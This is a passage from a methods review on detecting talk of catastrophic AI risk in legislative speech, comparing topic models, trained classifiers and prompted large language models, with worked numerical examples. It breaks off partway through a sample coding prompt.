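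In practice the computer knows neither the shares nor the word probabilities. One common solution, Gibbs sampling, begins by giving every word a random topic. The computer then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. The probability of choosing topic k for word v in text t is proportional to:

(nₖᵥ + β) / (nₖ + Vβ) × (nₜₖ + α)

Here nₖᵥ is the number of times word v currently has topic k in the collection, nₖ is the total number of words with topic k, V is the vocabulary size, and nₜₖ is the number of words in this text with topic k. The counts exclude the word under review. The fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the last factor measures how much of the text already belongs to the topic.

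Suppose V is 1,000, β is 0.01 and α is 1. "Control" accounts for 20 of the 990 words assigned to rivalry and 60 of the 1,990 assigned to regulation, and this text has 6 other words assigned to rivalry and 3 to regulation. Rivalry scores 0.020 × 7 = 0.14 and regulation scores 0.030 × 4 = 0.12, so the word has a 54% chance of being assigned to rivalry. Repeating this process many times gradually turns the random starting assignments into recognizable topics. Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020), in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models*, made 3,000 passes over 4,421 bills from Congress.

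LDA ignores word order. If researchers reduce "controls" to "control" before fitting the model, as they often do, LDA treats "humans control AI" and "AI controls humans" as the same text. This limits its usefulness for studying loss of control.

### Adding dates and parties

Researchers usually want to know whether topics differ between years or parties. They can average LDA's topic shares for each group afterwards, but the structural topic model builds such differences into the estimate. It gives each text a score for every topic and converts the scores into shares:

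ηₜ ~ Normal(xₜγ, S)

θₜₖ = exp(ηₜₖ) / [exp(ηₜ₁) + exp(ηₜ₂) + …]

The list xₜ holds facts about the text, such as its date, the speaker's party and the chamber. The model estimates γ, which is how much each fact raises or lowers each topic's score. S describes the remaining variation. If three topics have equal scores, each has an expected share of about a third. If a date after ChatGPT's release adds 1 to the score for regulation, regulation's share rises to 2.72 / 4.72, or 58%.

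The model can also allow the wording of a topic to differ between groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. The researcher then has to check that the topic's name fits both.

Chirita et al. (2026) combined a structural topic model with frame analysis to study the national AI strategies of EU member states. They found that emphasis shifted over time from economic opportunity to governance, compliance and risk management. A government can write at length about risk management without mentioning catastrophe, so this trend doesn't measure the narrower frame of catastrophic risk.

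### Clustering by meaning

*BERTopic* (Grootendorst 2022) groups passages by meaning. A language model gives each whole passage an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. UMAP shortens the embeddings, because distances between very long ones are uninformative. A clustering program, HDBSCAN, then looks for dense groups of passages and leaves out isolated ones as noise.

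BERTopic picks words to describe each cluster only after forming it. Each word's weight is:

weight = f × log(1 + A / F)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the cluster, F is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. If A is 10,000 and "AI" appears 200 times in a cluster and 6,000 times overall, its weight is 196. If "superintelligence" appears 60 times in the same cluster and 80 times overall, its weight is 290. The rarer word ranks higher because it is more distinctive of the cluster.

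This method could group the MI5 phrase about systems that "may evade human oversight" with passages about "loss of control", although they share few words. Its main weakness is that it assigns each passage to a single topic. Grootendorst suggests using the clustering program's probabilities as a rough substitute for topic shares, but notes that training still does not account for passages that mix topics.

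The two approaches also tend to group different words. Xiao and colleagues compared 17 topic models on nine collections of text, running most combinations ten times. Models based on word counts tended to group words from the same scene, such as "dog" and "bone". Models that use embeddings also grouped words of the same kind, such as "dog" and "wolf". In AI hearings, a word-count topic might join "pathogen", "laboratory" and "terrorist", while an embedding topic might join "pandemic", "war" and "earthquake". The word-count topic would be closer to a frame because it at least contains the parts of one story.

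Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) nevertheless preferred BERTopic in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*. They compared both methods' output on AI policy texts with their own manual analysis and judged BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret.

### Choices that change the topics

A topic model cannot determine the correct number of topics, because that number depends on the research question. Using too few merges unrelated subjects, while using too many splits one subject into near-copies. Researchers sometimes choose the number for convenience. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used ten topics for each area of AI policy, to standardize comparisons and match the maximum number of items in its scoring scheme. A study that reports a trend should show that the trend holds with, say, 20, 40 and 80 topics.

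Passage length affects which topics a model finds. Congressional hearings in *CoCoHD* average more than 33,000 words, so a 200-word warning makes up about 0.6% of an average hearing and will hardly affect its topic shares. Splitting hearings into paragraphs helps, but very short passages contain few words from which LDA can infer topics. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) kept only the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, which reduced newspaper articles from an average of 789 words to 84. Using whole articles gave similar results but fewer topics specific to AI.

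Researchers also remove stop words such as "the" and "of", which are so common that they would otherwise fill every topic. Many standard lists include "not", so removing stop words can make "AI will not destroy us" identical to "AI will destroy us". Researchers often remove rare words too. Eshima and colleagues dropped every word that appeared fewer than 11 times in their bills. This step is normal, but it could delete "superintelligence" from a small set of hearings. With BERTopic, researchers can keep stop words until the embeddings are finished, as Golpayegani and colleagues did, because the language model uses the whole sentence.

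The last choice is how to label the topics. Golpayegani and colleagues call a cluster found by the program a "topic" and an expert's interpretation of it a "theme". BERTopic produced 227 clusters from their EU documents. Two of the researchers labelled the clusters independently and then agreed on a final list of 100 themes. About 14% of the clusters were too incoherent to interpret, and some coherent ones needed two or three themes.

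Some articles in a topic may not fit its label. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used LDA to find 18 topics in financial news, then checked whether 20 articles from each connected AI to an actual or possible harm. One of the 14 topics the study kept, whose top words included "trump", "tiktok" and "election", had 11 relevant articles out of 20. If those 20 were a random sample, the true share of relevant articles could be between about 32% and 77%. A rise in that topic could easily come from election news.

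### Checking the topics

The usual automatic check is coherence, which measures whether a topic's top words really occur together. A common version scores each pair of words a and b as:

log[p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a,b)

Here p(a) is the share of passages with word a, and p(a,b) is the share with both words. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts. If "pathogen" and "pandemic" each appear in 2% of passages and both appear in 1%, their score is 0.70. Grootendorst calls such measures only an indication of quality, and Xiao and colleagues note earlier findings that coherence doesn't reliably match human judgement.

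Word-intrusion tests measure whether a topic makes sense to people. A researcher takes five of the topic's top words, adds one that is common in another topic, and asks readers to find the intruder. In "china, military, chips, copyright, export, weapons", most people would choose "copyright". Random guesses would be right one time in six, or about 17%, so if readers find the intruder only 20% of the time, the topic has no clear meaning to them.

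The topics a model finds can depend on its random starting point, so researchers run the model several times and match up the topics to see whether they are stable. Suppose one run assigns 400 passages to "AI safety", another assigns 250, and 200 appear in both. The overlap is 200 out of 450 distinct passages, or 44%, which is too low to support a claim about how often legislators discuss AI safety. Eshima and colleagues ran their models five times and found that ordinary LDA varied more between runs than a version that used keywords.

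None of these checks shows that a topic captures the intended concept, which requires comparison with hand-coded passages.

### Why a rare frame disappears

A topic only collects words that occur together, so it is not the same as a frame. Like a word count, a topic model would probably group much of Mark Beall's and Thomas Mahnken's testimony together, although only Beall warned of losing control. People who say that AI will wipe out humanity also use much the same words as people who call the idea absurd. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) likewise argues that LDA, structural topic models and BERTopic often fall short when researchers want to identify frames or narratives.

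Topic models are especially likely to miss rare frames. With 30 topics, the average topic holds about 3.3% of the text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI passages, or 1%, warn of catastrophe. A topic usually improves the model's fit more if it separates two large subjects than if it is reserved for those 100 passages. If all 100 end up in a "national security" topic of 800 passages, they make up an eighth of it. Words such as "extinction" may then not appear among the topic's top ten words, and someone reading only the topic list would conclude that nobody had raised the subject.

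LDA can miss policy areas even when it is given the right number of topics. Eshima and colleagues ran it with 21 topics on bills that human coders had already sorted into 21 policy areas. LDA mixed immigration, the main subject of 52 bills (1.2%), with crime. Labor and foreign trade each made up about 2.5% of the bills, but neither got a recognizable topic, while two topics were mostly about transportation.

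Topics vary in size, so a rare frame can get its own topic if its vocabulary is distinctive enough. Researchers can make this more likely by removing passages that aren't about AI and by raising the number of topics. But getting the average topic down to 1% of the text would take 100 topics, and someone would have to read and label them all.

BERTopic can lose rare frames in two other ways. If the passages expressing a frame are too few or too scattered to form a dense group, the clustering program treats them as noise. If they do form a small cluster, it may still disappear when the researcher asks for fewer topics, because BERTopic reduces the number by repeatedly merging the least common topic with the one most similar to it.

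### Giving the model some words

Seeded or guided topic models let the researcher name a topic in advance and supply a few words for it. In the version by Eshima and colleagues, keyATM, a word from a seeded topic comes either from the topic's full vocabulary or from its keyword list. The word's overall probability is:

(1 − π) × probability in the full vocabulary + π × probability in the keyword list

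The model estimates π, the chance of drawing a word from the keyword list. If π is 0.1 and "extinction" has a probability of 0.001 in the full vocabulary and 0.2 in the keyword list, its overall probability is 0.0209, about 21 times as high as without the list. The model can still learn other words for the topic from the texts, which is an advantage over a fixed dictionary. For example, it could assign a passage that mentions "pandemic" but no keyword to the topic if "pandemic" often appears near the keywords elsewhere.

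On the congressional bills, keyATM separated immigration from crime and found recognizable topics for labor and foreign trade. It failed on government operations, the largest category, which contains almost 20% of the bills. The keywords came from a general description of the category and seldom appeared in the bills. A catastrophe topic seeded with "existential risk" and "superintelligence" could have the same problem if most witnesses describe disasters in plainer language.

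*Seeded Poisson Factorization* (2025) reports that a newer seeded model still works with imperfect keywords. Its main test used Amazon customer feedback, with product categories as topics. Customers usually name the product they bought, so these topics are much easier to detect than a rare frame that speakers can express in many ways.

In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) studied how EU policy documents and media discussed risk after ChatGPT's release. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the study's method as guided BERTopic combined with manual reading. The main concerns were cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education about AI, and risks at scale. "At scale" could include catastrophe, but could equally mean a biased hiring program that affects millions of applicants.

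A seeded topic appears in the results because the researcher specified it, so its presence isn't evidence that legislators use the frame. Researchers can check this by applying the same keywords to hearings on farming or veterans' benefits. If the catastrophe topic takes up 2% of AI hearings and 2% of farming hearings, it is measuring something other than talk of AI catastrophe.

### Discourse atoms

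Anthis and colleagues took a different route to small topics by grouping words instead of passages. They used 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from verified Twitter accounts, ending in April 2023. From these they made word embeddings and then looked for a limited set of "discourse atoms", directions in the embedding space from which a computer can approximately rebuild every word:

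word ≈ a₁ × atom₁ + a₂ × atom₂ + …

Most of the weights are zero, so each word uses only a few atoms. "Drone", for example, might have a large weight on a military atom and a smaller one on an atom for consumer devices. The researchers name each atom after reading the words closest to it. They say LDA typically loses coherence at 10 to 20 topics, while this method can produce 100 or 200.

An atom can capture a theme that takes up little of the text, as long as its words appear often enough for the embedding to place them accurately. This is probably why the Twitter results include an atom labelled "Existential Risk", whose nearest words are "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Few topic models with 30 topics would have isolated it.

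The newspaper atom labelled "X-risk Campaigns" is less convincing. Its nearest terms are "campaign to stop", "our everyday", "doomsday", "originally appeared" and "autonomous weapons". "Originally appeared" looks like a leftover from republished articles, and "campaign to stop" probably comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons. Such weapons may be dangerous without posing an existential risk.

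Anthis and colleagues describe atoms as building blocks that speakers combine into larger frames. For example, an entrepreneur might combine the atom for computer chips with one about a new industrial revolution, while a critic might combine it with one about fear. They used 57 interviews with AI professionals to help interpret the atoms. To chart selected Twitter atoms over time, they counted uses of up to 50 words close to each atom. The charts are therefore dictionary counts based on a computer-generated word list, and a tweet mocking the singularity would increase the count for existential risk.

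Applying the method to Congress would also require more text than AI hearings alone provide. The newspaper extracts contain about 31 million words and the tweets about 33 million. The AI Index's 107 hearings on AI would contain around 4 million words if they were of average length. A researcher could train the word embeddings on all congressional hearings, but the embeddings for "control" and "alignment" might then mostly reflect debates about borders and highways.

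### Four legislatures and a stable story

The most relevant study of legislatures combines a topic model with human coding. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyzed speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the study used BERTopic, and two coders then independently sorted the results into themes.

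Talk of AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. American speakers emphasized defence, while those in Singapore connected AI with innovation and the workforce. The European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members spoke relatively little about AI, and mostly about its regulation.

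Suter and colleagues do not name catastrophic risk among the frames in their summary of results, but legislative discussion of it may fall under other frames. Jeff Alstott warned the Senate about an AI-assisted pandemic and called for safeguards, so his warning could fit under regulation, and Beall's testimony could fit under defence. A rise in talk of regulation is also weak evidence of growing alarm, particularly in the European Parliament, which was negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT appeared.

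Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024 and that even ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. This seems at first to contradict the finding of a surge. Throughout the period, the documents portrayed the actors positively, treated AI as something governments can control, and called for coordinated regulation.

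Goldmann's conference paper *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments* shows how narrative coding works. People coded about 1,400 narratives by hand in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the German Bundestag, recording elements such as the setting and the type of plot. Both parliaments mostly told "stories of control", in which AI brings problems that policy can manage. The next most common plot was improvement in the European Parliament and decline in the Bundestag.

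Discussion of AI could therefore grow tenfold without changing the share devoted to stories of control. Legislators could also move from one topic to another and still tell stories of control, whether about research funding, facial recognition or extinction.

Showing that the two findings conflict would require evidence that the Parliament's plots changed as its topics did. This is hard to judge from 18 documents over five years, because a modest change after ChatGPT could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample. Coding the plots in a random sample of the speeches that Suter and colleagues collected would test this directly. If stories of control made up a similar share before and after November 2022, both findings would hold for the same speeches.

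## Classifiers trained on hand-coded passages

Hand-coded passages can also train a program to code the rest, an approach called supervised classification. It suits a narrow frame better than a topic model does, because the researcher decides in advance what the program should look for and teaches it with examples. The work has six steps:

1. People code a sample of passages under the codebook, for instance 1 for an invocation of catastrophic risk and 0 for anything else.
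2. The researcher splits the sample into a training set, a validation set for making choices, and a test set that stays untouched until the end.
3. A program turns each passage into numbers.
4. The program fits a model that predicts the training set's codes from those numbers.
5. The researcher uses the validation set to choose a threshold, the predicted probability above which a passage counts as positive.
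6. After measuring precision and recall on the test set, the researcher applies the model to all the uncoded passages.

The test set has to be separate because a flexible model can memorize the passages it trained on and score almost perfectly on them.

### Logistic regression on word counts

Like the detector of chatbot-written motions, logistic regression adds up a weight for every word in a passage. It then converts the total into a probability:

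s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x is the number of times a word appears in the passage, w is the word's weight, and b is a starting score, which is low when the frame is rare. Suppose b is −5 and the weights are 3 for "extinction", 2 for "humanity" and 1 for "control". A passage that uses "humanity" and "control" once each scores −2, which gives a probability of 12%. Adding "extinction" once raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%.

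The computer looks for the weights that make the average loss across the training passages as small as possible:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The code y is 1 for an invocation and 0 otherwise. If the passage above is an invocation, a prediction of 12% gives a loss of 2.1 and a prediction of 73% gives a loss of 0.3. Most programs also add a penalty for large weights. Without it, a word that occurs in a single positive passage, such as the name of a witness's home town, could get a very large weight.

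This method has an advantage over a plain dictionary because its weights can be negative. If "industry" mostly appears in passages coded as lacking the frame, its weight could lower the score of Danielle Coffey's "existential threat to our industry" below the threshold. But like LDA, the model ignores word order, although counting pairs of neighbouring words helps a little.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

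Political scientists later replaced word counts with word embeddings, and more recently turned to fine-tuning BERT, according to *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (2024). BERT is a transformer, a neural network that adjusts each word's embedding (a list of numbers representing the word) to fit the surrounding words. "Control" therefore gets different numbers in "export control" and in "lose control of AI".

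The model first learns to predict hidden words in huge amounts of uncoded text. Fine-tuning then adds a final layer and adjusts the whole network using the hand-coded passages. The final layer can be the same logistic formula as before, with the numbers the network computes for a passage replacing word counts.

A fine-tuned model can learn distinctions that word counts miss, such as who controls whom, or whether "not" applies to "extinction". It can also recognize paraphrases. If the training set contains "terrorists could build a bioweapon", the model may flag Jeff Alstott's "a lone actor can cause a pandemic killing millions", although the two sentences share almost no words.

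A pretrained language model needs fewer coded passages because it has already been trained on a lot of English text. In *A Comparison of Methods in Political Science Text Classification*, Terechshenko found that two such models, RoBERTa and XLNet, matched or beat several older methods with less training data, and that the gain in accuracy was especially large for small samples.

RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignores the rest. According to Wang's *Online Appendix*, 533 of 4,165 sampled parliamentary speeches exceeded this limit. The model would miss a warning at the end of a long opening statement, which is another reason to split hearings into paragraphs.

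### Too few examples

If 1% of passages carry the frame, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten positives, but could easily contain five or fifteen. If 30% of the sample goes into the test set, that set has about three positives, and with three, measured recall can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The seven positives in the training set might all come from two speakers.

Coding more passages at random eventually yields enough positive examples, but getting 300 would take about 30,000 passages. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, each of which can bias the result.

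Keyword-enriched sampling means coding mostly passages that contain words associated with the topic. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) used it in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* for speeches about immigration, which make up about 1% of the Congressional Record. They chose passages with an extensive keyword list, and 3,643 of the 7,626 coded passages were relevant. A random sample of that size would have contained about 76 relevant ones.

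A classifier trained only on passages that contain listed keywords may miss frames expressed in other words, and a test on the same kind of passages won't reveal the problem. Suppose the keywords occur in 40% of the passages that invoke a frame, and the classifier finds 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. A test on keyword passages would give a recall of 90%, but the true figure is 54% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3). Researchers can guard against this by also coding some passages without keywords.

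Enrichment can also make precision look far too high. A classifier that finds 90% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives has a precision of 95% in a sample that is half positive. Among 10,000 passages with 100 positives, it would flag 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, a precision of 15%.

In active learning, a model's predictions determine which passages people code next. Coders label a few hundred passages, the model trains on them and scores the rest, and the coders then label the passages with probabilities near 50%, where the model is least certain. After a few rounds, the training set contains many useful borderline cases. But this process never selects passages that the model confidently and wrongly rejects. If the first batch contains no warnings about pandemics, Alstott's testimony might never reach a coder. Adding some random passages to every round reduces this risk. The resulting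 sample also can't be used to estimate prevalence, because passages were selected for being difficult.

Class weights increase the penalty for errors on positives without changing the sample. With 99 negatives for each positive, a researcher might multiply the loss on every positive by 99, so that always predicting "no" no longer gives a low loss. This inflates the predicted probabilities. In logistic regression, it adds about 4.6 (the logarithm of 99) to the score, so a passage with a predicted probability of 50% has an actual probability of about 1%. Training on a sample that is half positive has the same effect. Averaging these probabilities will greatly overestimate prevalence. Weights also add no information, and if seven of the ten positives come from one senator, they multiply the penalty for failing to fit that senator's vocabulary by 99.

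### Moving the threshold

A threshold of 50% is only a convention. This invented example shows what happens to one classifier on 10,000 passages, 100 of which are invocations:

| Threshold | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |
| 50% | 120 | 70 | 58% | 70% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 45 | 40 | 89% | 40% | 0.55 |

The best threshold depends on how the results will be used. If people will read every flagged passage, the lowest threshold is attractive, because they can discard 210 false alarms in an afternoon but would never see the warnings that a higher threshold missed. If a newspaper will publish a list of members who raised extinction, the highest threshold is safer.

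For a chart of trends, the middle threshold gives a total of 120, fairly close to the true 100, but only because its 50 false alarms happen to offset its 30 misses. In a year with no invocations, the classifier would still raise about 50 false alarms.

Researchers should choose the threshold on the validation set, because trying several on the test set and reporting the best one makes the classifier look better than it is.

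### Models that fail on new text

Hand-coding is expensive, so researchers sometimes train a classifier on text that others have already coded and apply it to their own. *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models* (Wang 2023) proposes instead to fine-tune a model on a small coded sample from the corpus under study.

For AI risk, it seems wise to train a classifier on passages from the same type of source, legislature and period as the text it will classify. A model trained on news articles learns how journalists describe a warning, usually in the third person and with the expert's credentials. A model trained on text from the House of Lords may rely on phrases that nobody uses in Congress. A model trained on hearings from 2023, like a word list from that year, may miss phrases that became common by 2026.

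A classifier can transfer to new sources when its target looks much the same everywhere, which is much truer of questions than of warnings of catastrophe. Rudra and colleagues trained a classifier to identify questions and answers, using 60,756 of each from a Reddit forum and 2,344 of each from written questions in the UK Parliament. It did well on American hearings without any training examples from Congress. Its accuracy was lowest, at 83%, in the 117th Congress, the most recent one tested. That figure comes from 191 turns, so the dip may be due to chance. It may also reflect the unusually large number of merged turns in that Congress, since a turn that contains both a question and an answer has no correct label.

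A classifier can also learn who is speaking instead of what they say. Rudra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict whether a Republican or a Democrat had asked a question. It was right 92% of the time when speakers' names were left in the text, but only 59% when they were removed. Always guessing the larger party would have been right 52% of the time.

A classifier for AI risk could take the same shortcut. If many positive training passages come from Anthropic's Jack Clark, the company's name may get a high weight. The classifier would then flag Clark's remarks about chip exports and miss a warning about AI risk from a member who had never raised the subject. Deleting the speaker labels helps, but the remarks themselves still contain clues, since witnesses name their employers and senators mention their subcommittees.

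Party roles cause a subtler version of this problem. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, suspected that classifiers meant to detect ideology were detecting attack and defence instead. They trained a classifier on one parliament and tested it on another in which government and opposition had swapped places. A later version of the work, with Colin Morris, reports that performance "completely disintegrates" and that some words that had marked one party now marked the other. Opposition members may likewise use alarming language about a government's AI policy because they are in opposition, so a classifier trained under one government could register a change of power as a change in concern about AI.

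Looking at the words that most influence the predictions can reveal such shortcuts. Card and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the output of their immigration classifier and ranked the words by influence. "Hispanic" and "Latino" were strong signs of a favourable speech, even though speeches that mentioned Mexican immigrants were comparatively negative. This is probably partly because Democrats use both words more often and speak more favourably about immigration.

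### Holding out hearings and years

Splitting passages at random can hide all of these failures. If 80% of passages go into training and 20% into testing, a paragraph of testimony that is printed twice has a 32% chance of appearing in both sets. The test score then partly reflects how well the model recognizes a paragraph it was trained on. Even without duplicates, passages from one hearing share speakers, examples and catchphrases.

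A stricter test keeps all passages from a hearing on the same side of the split. An even stricter test holds out whole years. For example, the researcher could train on hearings from 2023 and 2024, choose the threshold using hearings from 2025, and test on hearings from 2026.

Running all three tests shows where a classifier fails. Suppose its F1 score is 0.80 with a random split, 0.68 on new hearings and 0.55 on a new year. The first drop suggests that it learned quirks of particular hearings, and the second suggests that the language or the speakers have changed. A researcher can separate a change in language from a change in speakers by also holding out speakers, so that nobody in the test set appears in the training set. If the classifier does well on new speakers from the same years but badly on 2026, changing language is the likelier cause. Each held-out group needs enough positive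 passages, which may mean coding extra passages from the latest year.

In a related check, Card and colleagues trained separate models on the earlier and later parts of their data and found that both gave similar overall results for the years in between. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one period's labels, but it doesn't measure how well either model codes single passages from a period it wasn't trained on.

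### From newspaper frames to 140 years of speeches

Much of the work on training computers to recognize frames goes back to the Policy Frames Codebook, which Boydstun, Card and colleagues presented in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (2014). Its 15 categories are meant for any policy issue, and they include economics, morality, legality, health and safety, security and defence, and "other".

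Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, had 19 undergraduates apply the categories to more than 14,000 newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two coders. Agreement on an article's main frame rose as the coding rules and training improved. Agreement on exactly which words expressed a frame stayed very low, from 0.08 to 0.23, which suggests that short, precisely marked phrases may be unreliable training data.

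The codebook's categories are too broad to work well for catastrophic risk. Alstott's warning would go under health and safety, along with remarks about medical software, or under security and defence, along with remarks about military procurement.

The 2022 immigration study is much closer to what a study of AI hearings would need. Card and colleagues started from 17 million congressional speeches made between 1880 and 2020. Five research assistants coded whether passages were about immigration and, if so, whether they were favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Card and colleagues first trained RoBERTa further on uncoded congressional speeches to adapt it to the language, then fine-tuned it on the coded passages. Their published code, *us immigration speeches*, also adds tone labels from the Media Frames Corpus to the training data.

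| Task | Agreement between coders (alpha) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About immigration or not | 0.76 | about 90% |
| Favourable, unfavourable or neutral | 0.48 | 65% |

The 90% figure can't apply to ordinary speeches, because wrongly flagging 10% of the speeches on other subjects would have produced about 1.7 million false positives, and the classifier found only about 200,000 immigration speeches in total. The likely reason is that negatives chosen by keyword, such as a speech about migrating birds, are much harder to classify than a speech about farm loans. A test on passages chosen by keyword can therefore understate or overstate precision on the full corpus, depending on how hard the chosen negatives are.

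The main finding of Card and colleagues, that the parties have moved steadily apart on immigration since the late 1970s, is more reliable than their classifier's 65% accuracy on tone suggests. Most of the errors confused neutral speeches with one of the extremes, and few confused the extremes with each other. Many of these errors should cancel out, because the paper reports the favourable share minus the unfavourable share. The hand codes alone also showed very similar patterns. A study of AI risk would be more vulnerable to classification errors, because confusing a reported warning with an asserted one changes the result directly.

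The classifiers in this study detect a subject and a tone, but the team used word lists to detect its 14 frames, such as "crime" and "family". The study is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a trained classifier can detect frames in legislative speech.

*Framing Migration* (Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues, 2025) reused the American speeches, extended them to July 2025 and added 118,603 statements from the UK Parliament. It gave a language model written instructions instead of training a classifier. On 100 statements, the two human coders agreed at a kappa of only 0.42 across four stances (solidarity with migrants, opposition, a mixture, or neither). The model's kappa was 0.69 with one coder and 0.35 with the other, so a study with only one human coder could have reported either figure. British parties were closer to each other on migration than American parties were. British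 members also mixed sympathetic and restrictive language much more often, and the model classified the underlying intent of most of these mixed statements as supporting restriction.

### Nuclear power, modified crops and AI

The closest study of a dangerous technology is *Measuring Nuclear Democracy* (2026), which covers discussion of nuclear energy in the German Bundestag and two news weeklies. It also used a prompted model, GPT-5, because no coded passages were available for training. The team searched for four German terms for nuclear energy and took each matching sentence with the two before and the two after it. This gave 31,903 passages, 13,021 of them from the Bundestag.

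Three people coded 200 passages for comparison. They began with five degrees of support for nuclear energy but couldn't consistently separate strong views from mild ones, so they switched to positive, neutral and negative. On the Bundestag passages, their average kappa was 0.62, and GPT-5 reached a precision of 83% and a recall of 81%. On news articles, precision fell to 59%. All three coders had marked 82% of those articles as neutral, so there were few positive or negative views to find, and false alarms lowered precision more.

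The coders also marked 13 issues, such as reactor safety, cost and waste. The team kept the seven on which it judged the coders' agreement good enough and dropped the rest, including cost and reliability. The same rule makes sense for AI risk, since a model can hardly learn a distinction that people can't make. The results look plausible, as attention to reactor safety peaked after the Chernobyl disaster. But reactor safety covers everything from a faulty valve to a meltdown, so even this study doesn't isolate catastrophic risk. The team found little talk of nuclear weapons and noted that debates on armament may not have used any of the four search terms. A study that collects passages by searching for "artificial intelligence" could miss warnings about "autonomous weapons" in the same way.

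Researchers have applied trained models to one technology debate in Congress, over genetically modified organisms. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, an open language model, to analyze hearings on that topic and on abortion. The program reads the text in three-sentence windows, moving forward one sentence at a time, and keeps the window with the highest confidence when several overlap. On standard test collections, F1 was 80–86% for finding arguments and 71–78% for stance. Those collections are not hearings, so the scores may not hold for hearings.

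No classifier trained on hand-coded passages about AI risk in legislative text appears to have been published. In the nearest study, *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing*, a prompted model sorted sentences from European Parliament debates on AI into 11 categories, with an accuracy of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.73. Two of the categories, "AI Risks" and "AI Concerns", would be hard to tell apart, and none covers catastrophe. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) also used a language model to analyze speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) manually analyzed six Senate hearings on AI oversight, but it looked for shared assumptions about AI, so it doesn't supply the yes-or-no codes a classifier needs.

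The small size of the hearing collection may explain the gap. The AI Index's hearings on AI contain roughly 4 million words, or some 40,000 paragraphs of 100 words. If 1% of those paragraphs warn of catastrophe, only about 400 do. To find 300 of them by random sampling and train a classifier, a team would have to code about three-quarters of the collection. Coding all of it at 30 seconds per paragraph would take one person about 330 hours, so a team with enough coders could skip the classifier. Training one makes more sense for millions of parliamentary speeches, provided that the coded sample includes every parliament and year in the study.

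## Coding with large language models

A large language model can code passages from written instructions alone, so a team doesn't need hundreds of hand-coded examples before it starts. Using one is also cheap. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran nine models on 34 coding tasks from political science and reported a price of about $71 for 16,425 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At that rate, coding the roughly 40,000 paragraphs in the AI Index's hearings would cost about $170, whereas one person would need about 330 hours to code them.

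Accuracy depends heavily on the task. In Hilbig's test, the commercial models had an average F1 of 0.70 on tasks with one or two categories and short instructions, but 0.57 on tasks with many categories or several answers per passage.

### The usual procedure

A typical study has five steps:

1. A keyword search collects every passage that might concern AI. The word list should be broad, because later steps can remove false hits but can't recover passages that the search missed.
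2. A program sends each passage to the model with a prompt that contains the codebook.
3. The prompt asks for structured output, meaning fixed fields with a short list of permitted values, and for a quotation that supports the code.
4. The team keeps the model version, the settings and the prompt the same for every passage, and publishes them.
5. People code a sample without seeing the model's answers, and the team compares the two.

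The quotation lets a reviewer check a decision quickly, as in the AI Index's pipeline for laws. A program can also check that the quoted words occur in the passage, which catches quotations that the model made up.

Putting several passages into one request saves time but can cause strange errors. When Hilbig sent news reports about protests ten at a time, GPT-5.5 returned unusable answers for 68% of them. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 50 texts at a time and asked which were fake news. With one prompt, the model labelled every text in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "exclude". A second run on one of the "indeterminate" batches changed all 50 labels. For a rare frame, sending one passage per request is worth the extra time.

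### A prompt for catastrophic risk

The codebook entry for catastrophic risk needs few changes to become a prompt:

```
Read the whole speaking turn below, then code the marked passage.

Does the speaker raise the possibility that AI will cause mass death, lasting loss of human control, or damage on a similar scale? Answer "yes" whether the speaker asserts, reports, asks about, or dismisses this possibility.

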